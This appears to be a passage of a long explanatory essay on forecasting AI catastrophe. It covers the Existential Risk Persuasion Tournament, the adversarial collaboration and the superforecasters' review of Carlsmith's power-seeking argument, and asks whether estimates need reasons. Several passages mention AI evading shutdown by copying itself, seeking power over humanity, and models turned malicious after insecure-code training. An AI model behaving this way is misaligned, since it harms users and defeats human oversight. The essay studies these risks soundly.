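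## What happened when AI risk forecasters exchanged reasons

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people tried to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

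The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), offered forecasters between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how active and accurate they were. They forecast alone at first and then in teams. The organisers asked for detailed rationales, gave prizes for good ones and had each team summarise its members' arguments.

Nobody could check forecasts about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant dates. Each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer these predictions were to the actual forecasts. This method rewards people for knowing what others believe, even if the others are wrong.

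The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as Rose Hadshar and the institute reported them. A catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
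| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

In the teams' summaries, forecasters who thought extinction unlikely wrote that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and humanity would defend itself. Others wrote that AI might use engineered diseases, or improve itself until it found another method, and that it might need to succeed only once.

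They also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as much) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

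### Four months with little movement

The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This counts against the idea that arguing with people who disagree corrects mistakes, since the participants had opponents to argue with, time to do it, and money to gain by persuading them.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because they had little fear of embarrassment. A forecaster who is wrong about next year will soon find out, but nobody will score a forecast about 2100 for decades. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these people also overestimated how worried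 others were. The first finding can also be explained without this bias, because someone who thinks that only much more powerful AI will be dangerous has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the near future.

Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said that writing legible notes took a lot of effort and that other people's notes were often hasty and hard to read. Feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten most of the question. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. Another participant wanted live calls because he doubted that comment threads could handle subjects this complex. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

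The tournament tested exchanging reasons more than writing them. Everyone had to write rationales, so there was no comparison group that forecast without them. Even the effect of the exchange is uncertain, because no comparison group saw only the other forecasters' numbers, as some Delphi panels do. The lack of movement in the forecasts still makes it unlikely that reading the other side's reasons had a large effect, unless something else pushed people the opposite way.

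The estimates may also depend heavily on the form of the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave odds, such as 1 in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on superforecasters and experts, but nobody had tested them.

Reciprocal scores don't show who was right either. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best-scoring AI experts put it at 0.24%. Both figures are well below the medians for their groups. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. They are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from knowing each other rather than from understanding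 AI.

### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
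|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. Rapid progress in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and together they may favour the experts' forecasts by around 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

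Experts did not have the same advantage elsewhere. They expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate.

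Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Months of writing and discussion therefore did not make the typical participant more accurate than a formula that needs no rationale. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, since many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

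All the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero, so these results don't help a reader decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. Because the resolved questions also covered energy and weapons, a general accuracy score could hide a link between risk estimates and accuracy about AI alone. The follow-up can't show whether rationales helped, because it compares groups that had all written them.

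### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had spent too little time on the arguments about AI, so the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

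The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The organisers chose them partly for the quality of their rationales. The concerned group had 11 experts. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and through a wider search for researchers.

This format avoided several problems that tournament participants had complained about. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups learned to summarise the other side's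 arguments well.

After exchanging reasons, the sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed greatly about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

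Even this small change may owe little to the sceptics' arguments, judging by the participants' own explanations. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 that spring. One had moved some probability from an existential catastrophe to a takeover by AI, one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, and one gave no explanation. The participants could be wrong about what influenced them, as the stockings shoppers were.

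The collaboration had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of the news. It is still stronger evidence than the tournament that the disagreement isn't explained by a lack of effort or understanding. Its main weakness is that the organisers picked people who strongly disagreed. Someone who has already heard and rejected most of the arguments may be harder to persuade than someone who is undecided.

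### What they still disagreed about

Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. She will lower her estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. At least half of the people in each group had a crux roughly as informative as this one.

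One of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Concerned participants wanted to know how AI safety research would turn out, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

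The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Many sceptics considered even a 1% risk of catastrophe alarmingly high. But they expected AI's effects to take much longer than the concerned group did. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

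The two sides also started from different comparisons. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Readers can understand both observations and partly check them, but neither shows which comparison fits AI better. That choice may rest on tacit judgment, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" may cause some of the disagreement.

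They also found that concerned participants trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than sceptics did. A commenter on the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) suggested that the positions themselves might explain this, since someone who expects a break from the past has to explain how it would happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. If so, a concerned forecaster will tend to write a longer rationale whether or not she is right.

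### Reviewing one argument step by step

The exercises so far let people give whatever reasons they liked. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment instead had superforecasters review one detailed argument, a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had argued that AI systems might seek power over people, and he split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. For each step, he estimated a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. As *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* explains, he then multiplied them:

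0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first three figures cover whether people can build sufficiently capable AI, whether they will have strong incentives to, and whether systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build. The other three cover whether some systems then cause enormous damage by seeking power, whether this leaves humanity powerless, and whether that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

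The superforecasters put the overall probability at 1%, as Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. They gave the last three steps 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. Even if the first three steps were certain, multiplying the group's answers would give only half of its overall figure. Each forecaster's own answers could still be consistent, because a person who gives one step a low probability may give another a high one, and group figures don't show such patterns.

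The superforecasters also answered questions that did not follow Carlsmith's steps. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than double their other answer. The later date accounts for some of the difference, and the way the questions divided the problem may also account for some.

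Splitting an argument into steps can lower an estimate. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticizes Carlsmith for listing what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what it would take to reach lasting safety. Suppose a forecaster thinks of six things that must all go wrong and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. If she instead thinks of six things that must all go right and gives each of those 80%, she gets a 26% chance of safety and a 74% risk of catastrophe. Careful probabilities would agree under both framings, but people who give every step a moderately high probability will get different answers.

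Carlsmith acknowledged this problem in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He replied that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must all be true for it to hold. He also added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer steps and in both positive and negative forms.

It is hard to tell what effect the review had on the superforecasters. Working through someone else's scenario might have made it seem more likely, as explaining an Expos win did for the baseball fans. Their 1% estimate for existential catastrophe by 2070 is higher than the 0.38% that superforecasters in the tournament gave for extinction by 2100. However, existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which people survive, and the two groups may have differed. A fair test would have had some superforecasters estimate the same risk without reading the report.

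About a year after writing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. After the superforecasters later reviewed it, he moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their views. Good Judgment published the individual reviews, so other readers could check the reasons behind the numbers.

### Panels that collect reasons over time

In June 2025 the institute began following forecasters for longer, through a three-year series of surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Members of the public also answer questions.

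*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of rationales. The researchers use the rationales to find out why some people expect rapid progress and others don't, and what makes them uncertain. They publish these explanations with the numbers, so when forecasts vary widely, readers can learn what the disagreement is about.

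Another way to locate a disagreement is to ask people what they would expect if some fact were settled. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters said what they would expect after each of several hypothetical developments in AI research. If two people agree about what would follow from a development, they mainly disagree about whether it will happen.

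Rationales can also help when a question is confusing, because they often show how a forecaster understood it, which a figure such as 25% can't do alone. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that one of the panel's questions asked what share of panellists would choose a scenario of rapid progress, not how likely the scenario was, and thought that many respondents had probably misread it. The institute corrected its description of the question but said that this did not affect its main findings.

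By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters' median date for AI outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2047, and experts' was 2050.

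In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035, five years later than experts expected. The panel has different members and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests superforecasters have changed their expectations more than experts have. Watching AI improve probably changed superforecasters' expectations more than reading arguments had. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. But these questions are about what AI will be able to do, and someone can expect rapid progress and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

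In the 2026 wave, the institute repeated a question from its first survey, so researchers can compare a panellist's old and new reasons as well as her numbers. The institute also asked the panel when AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Once the answer to a question like this is known, researchers can check which reasons accompanied the most accurate forecasts. To learn whether writing reasons made the forecasts more accurate, they would have to ask a randomly chosen part of the panel for numbers alone.

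## Should estimates of AI catastrophe have to come with arguments?

Nobody has randomly assigned some forecasters of AI catastrophe to give reasons and others to give only a number. People who want to require arguments, and people who don't, therefore have to rely on results from other tasks. The case for requiring them runs like this:

1. Nobody will find out in time whether an estimate of AI catastrophe was right.
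2. Once people state their reasons, others can spot mistakes and combine what different people know.
3. So requiring reasons will make the estimates more accurate.

The case against requiring them is:

1. Some of the evidence behind an estimate is tacit.
2. People who have to give reasons replace that evidence with whatever they can put into words.
3. The estimates they then give are less accurate.
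4. So requiring reasons will distort the estimates.

Both arguments concern the accuracy of the forecaster's estimate. Whether the public is entitled to an explanation is a separate question, since citizens could have a right to hear reasons even if giving them did not make the estimate more accurate.

### Finding mistakes without outcomes

It is largely true that outcomes will come too late. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) add that a good record on other questions would not help much, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two people forecasting events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true chance. The other does the same, except that she says 1% whenever the true chance is lower. By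 their calculation, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 questions are enough. Only about 800 of these would concern events with a true chance below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of unlikely events could detect the exaggeration with far fewer questions. Nobody has a record like that on AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point still holds. But the lack of outcomes is no evidence that stating reasons helps, and it makes it harder to notice when stating them makes estimates less accurate.

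Stating reasons does expose some mistakes. Hickman (2024) gives an unintended example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk afterwards already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Readers can see the inconsistency only because Hickman wrote down the intermediate numbers.

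It is harder to spot when an author has given a reason too much weight. The graders in the forecasting tournament rated accurate forecasts hardly better than inaccurate ones. There is also little sign that people combine their evidence on this subject, since neither side in the study by Karger and colleagues moved the other much in four months of argument. So there is good evidence that stating reasons reveals inconsistencies, but little that it brings estimates of AI catastrophe closer to the truth.

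Some forecasters complain that the reasons published with forecasts are loose prose. They would prefer models with facts and numbers that a reader could adjust to see how the forecast changes, but say a tournament with dozens of questions leaves little time to build one. Sceptics reply that building such models takes a lot of work and that a number is often enough by itself. Few people ask a weather forecaster for reasons, and even unexplained numbers show where people disagree and when opinion shifts. But we trust weather forecasts because we can check them every day, and nobody has a comparable record on AI catastrophe.

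### What the words leave out

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) describes how a forecaster might rely on what she can state instead of what matters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and he predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2020 a report for Open Philanthropy made a much more elaborate comparison with the brain and gave a median date of 2050. Yudkowsky objected that the date depends on how fast new knowledge reduces the computing power that AI needs, which nobody knows how to graph. He thought the forecasters had instead used the quantity they could estimate. He also thought that alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would probably lead readers to "give more authority to the whole thing".

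If Yudkowsky is right, the report's explicit model was a poor guide, but that doesn't mean anyone's unstated judgment is better. He has said that he avoids turning his intuitions about dates into probabilities because he fears the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. But nobody can score an intuition until it becomes a number, so avoiding probabilities also prevents anyone from learning whether his fear is justified.

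The experiments partly support the case against giving reasons. Analyzing their reasons changed which jams and posters people preferred, so giving reasons can replace one judgment with another. The evidence that it makes predictions worse is weaker. Giving reasons made the basketball fans slightly less accurate, but explaining made little difference to how accurately people judged imaginary bugs.

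Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release it if the remaining problems are obscure. Solving a well-understood problem could then do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time to work on the obscure ones. If Dai is right, an official who counts only the risks that come with a clear argument will underestimate the total risk.

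One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The commenter also suggested that problems may be obscure because they matter less, in which case Dai's advice would draw talented people away from urgent work. Neither Dai nor the commenter had data on how closely a problem's clarity is correlated with its importance.

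Dai still wants people to explain the dangers they see, and the post concludes that making an obscure problem clear is almost as good as solving it. A few days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai listed examples of such problems, including the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously, and doubted that all of them could be made clear to the people who matter, even with great effort. An official who read both posts could reasonably ask for arguments while allowing for dangers that nobody has yet explained.

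### Whether anyone could have the skill

A forecaster loses something by replacing her tacit judgment only if that judgment was good. Kahneman and Klein would trust an intuition only if it came from practice with feedback in a setting with regular patterns. Nobody can have trained such an intuition for AI catastrophe itself, because nobody has seen one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that explicit methods fail too. In their view, we can't learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and we have no reliable theory to calculate from, as we do for asteroid impacts. They conclude that estimates of the risk are guesswork.

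People who train AI models may have a narrower skill, predicting how a change in training will affect a model's behavior, because they can test such predictions within days. One episode suggests that they were still often poor at this in early 2025. A group of researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models also became malicious in unrelated conversations. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the models encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans. Before publishing, the group asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a long list that included the real ones. The group reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025).

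This is weak evidence about researchers' skill in general, because surprising results are the most likely to become well known. For a fairer test, researchers could predict the results of a random sample of planned experiments, giving reasons for half of their predictions. That would measure how accurate their tacit judgment is and how having to give reasons affects it.

Even a real skill of this kind would cover only part of the question. A researcher with a feel for how models behave might know better than Carlsmith whether AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build, which he gave a 40% chance. But whether humanity would end up powerless depends on armies, governments and companies, which she doesn't learn about by training models. If she kept his other numbers but was certain that such AI will be much harder to build, his overall estimate of 5% would rise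 to about 13%. If she thought the chance was only 1%, it would fall to about 0.1%. So her skill could justify an estimate much lower than Carlsmith's, but not one as high as the concerned group's 20%.

Someone could instead point to a record of good judgment about AI as a whole. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grants that Yudkowsky may have thought about the subject more than anyone else, but argues that he has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career. As a teenager in 1999, for example, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI "transcendence" and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Yudkowsky quotes this prediction against himself and says he has since corrected the mistakes he knows of. A critic's selection of failures can't show how often he was right, but anyone who asks others to trust a judgment he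 can't explain needs a record that supports it, and Yudkowsky's doesn't.

### Audiences that want high or low numbers

People who know what an audience wants to hear tend to shift their answers towards it, so the effect of requiring reasons also depends on who will read them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pressure mostly pushes estimates up in AI safety. They write that a high p(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster, has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. They also think that worried people are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would raise the average estimate even if nobody adjusted theirs to please an audience.

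Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, complained that people in the effective altruism movement gave low numbers in public because those were easier to argue for and sounded less alarmist. His example was a 2016 article in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave a chance of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. This lower bound was enough to justify the work Karnofsky wanted to fund, but readers could not learn from it how likely he actually thought transformative AI was.

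Both accounts could be true, because the same forecaster may write for worried colleagues one week and sceptical officials the next. Carlsmith replied that people can also exaggerate to be cautious, and that he had tried to do neither. He held his 5% estimate loosely, giving a range of 0.1% to 40%. Forecasters may also misjudge what their audience thinks. Bensinger said that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disastrous failure above 10%, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah immediately offered to bet against this.

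Narayanan and Kapoor describe another kind of conformity, which comes from scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other. Now that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has published its medians, future forecasters can score well by adjusting those figures slightly. Their estimates might then converge even if no one has learned anything about AI.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen considers what happens when experts have to justify themselves to the public. Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, had warned that they would hide their real reasons and invent others. Nguyen thinks they may do something worse and act only on reasons non-experts can follow. In one of his examples, the rating service Charity Navigator for years judged charities mainly on how little they spent on staff and administration, which donors found easy to understand. Charities competed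 for better ratings by cutting these costs, often so far that they could no longer work effectively.

Nguyen's case studies concern institutions that are publicly rated, so they don't show how much an individual forecaster would change her estimate if she had to give reasons. They do suggest that specialists should be the ones to read those reasons. An AI researcher writing for other AI researchers can use technical evidence that she might leave out if her only readers were members of Congress. Specialists can share a blind spot, though, as they may have when models trained on insecure code turned malicious.

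### What the public is owed

Narayanan and Kapoor base their demand for explanations mainly on political legitimacy. Someone who predicts the winner of the Kentucky Derby owes nobody a reason, because people can ignore the prediction. A government that uses a forecast to restrict what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and it can do that only if the forecaster has explained the estimate. Their example is restrictions on openly released AI models, which would burden identifiable companies and users.

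This argument for publishing reasons would still hold if writing them made forecasters slightly less accurate, just as a court owes a losing party an explanation even if writing it doesn't improve the ruling. The argument therefore doesn't justify treating an explained estimate as more accurate. It is weaker when little is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts used to prepare for economic disruption need less justification than forecasts used to restrict AI.

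They place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. A commenter on their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. They also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman similarly asks by how much. That claim is also a forecast, and people who would face the danger have as much right to an explanation as people the rules would burden.

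Nguyen accepts that public scrutiny is sometimes necessary. He thinks it is most justified when the experts are likely to be corrupt or biased and the people checking them are careful and well-intentioned. Forecasters who work for AI companies have an obvious financial interest, and those who depend on AI safety grants may have one too. These interests give the public a good reason to ask for explanations, but they also mean the explanations may be self-serving.

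### From 20% to 8%

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Her editor asks for reasons, and she writes down four things that would have to happen: companies build AI powerful enough to overwhelm humanity (80%), they fail to make it safe (50%), nobody heeds the warning signs (50%), and the AI succeeds (40%). She assumes for each probability that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities multiply to 8%, and on reflection 8% seems right to her.

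She may have corrected a mistake. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, the forecaster Gregory Lewis said that breaking a question into steps tends to lower people's forecasts of political events, which often helps because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. But her steps may cover only one route to catastrophe. If other routes add 4 percentage points, the total should be 12%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, multiplied his own probabilities for three premises and got 77%. He thought this was a bit too low, partly because catastrophe could happen in ways that didn't quite fit all three.

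She can also work out how strong her unstated evidence would have to be. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 8% means odds of 1 to 11.5. To get from 8% back to 20%, she would need evidence about 2.9 times as likely to turn up when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. Even if she can't say what that evidence is, she can often say where it came from. Years of watching models evade their instructions would be a plausible source, unlike a frightening film.

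If she has to give one number, the choice depends on how likely each is to be right. The table shows how much each choice would add to her average Brier score (counting both options), compared with stating the true chance.

| True chance | Keep 20% | Keep 8% | Average them (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| 14% | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.029 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

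Averaging the two numbers is a sensible compromise for someone who can't tell what went wrong, because the average is never the worst choice. Equal weights make sense only if she trusts both numbers equally. If she thinks the 8% has a 75% chance of being right and the 20% has a 25% chance, her best single estimate is 11%. Keeping the 20% unadjusted is hard to defend unless she has a record of good judgments that she couldn't explain.

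If the forecaster gives a single number, readers can't see that her two estimates disagree. A government that acts only on risks of at least 10% would act at 14% but not at 8%, and it should know that the difference comes from something she can't explain. She could write, "My reasons support 8%. My first estimate was 20%, and I can't account for the difference." Readers who trust her experience can then lean towards 20%, and others can use the 8% and check its four steps. Reporting both estimates is the most informative option, provided that readers don't simply pick the number they prefer.

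Reporting both numbers also separates accuracy from justification. Officials could defend a costly restriction only with the reasons behind the 8%, because they can't explain the other 12 points to the people affected. Those 12 points might still justify something cheaper, such as paying researchers to find out what she has noticed.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a more formal way to show what an estimate is based on. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides a judgment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. He compares this to a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The certainty of rolling a star is 1/6, the certainty of not rolling one is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who judges only by the visible sides would put the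 probability of a star at 1/3.

On this approach, a 20% estimate could come from a forecaster with 0.2 for catastrophe, 0.8 against and no ignorance, or from one with 0.02 for, 0.08 against and 0.9 ignorance. The second forecaster should change her mind much more easily when new evidence arrives. Ignorance is different from tacit knowledge, however. The forecaster who moved from 20% to 8% may have strong evidence that she can't put into words, or none, so she would need to report the unexplained difference as well.

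### Recording, arguing both sides and keeping score

We can compare 20% with 8% only because the forecaster wrote down her first number before she looked for reasons. Doing so takes almost no effort, but she may then feel bound to defend that number, as people did when they gave an opinion before facing an audience. She should therefore keep it private until she has finished her reasons.

The editor can also ask for reasons on both sides. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) includes a template for language models that would work for people too. The forecaster describes one scenario in which the event happens and another in which it doesn't, and explains why the forecast is not higher or lower. Describing both scenarios should help offset the tendency to believe whatever one has just explained, but the benefit is uncertain because writing one reason for each option did not help in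 the general-knowledge experiment.

Under the same template, forecasters should give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most political questions, but on AI catastrophe it favours the sceptics on one of the main points in dispute, so an editor who wanted a fair test would leave it out.

Scoring forecasters on related questions that resolve soon is the only one of these safeguards that checks their judgment against what happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, and describes extending the results to distant questions as an open problem. Hickman thinks such scores can show whose understanding of AI to trust, since someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress is a poor guide to where it will lead. But the scores the Forecasting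 Research Institute has published so far don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

Scores on short-term questions could still show whether writing reasons improves a particular forecaster's estimates. Suppose that on 100 questions about AI, she typically lowers her estimate from about 20% to about 8% after writing her reasons. If about 20 of the events happen, she should put more trust in her first impressions, and if about 8 happen, in her reasons. With only 25 questions, she would be comparing 5 events with 2, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Short-term questions also tend to involve trends and test scores that are easy to put into words, so they may make written reasons look more helpful than they would be for estimating the risk of catastrophe.

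Some questions from the 2022 tournament won't resolve until 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.1 to 1.
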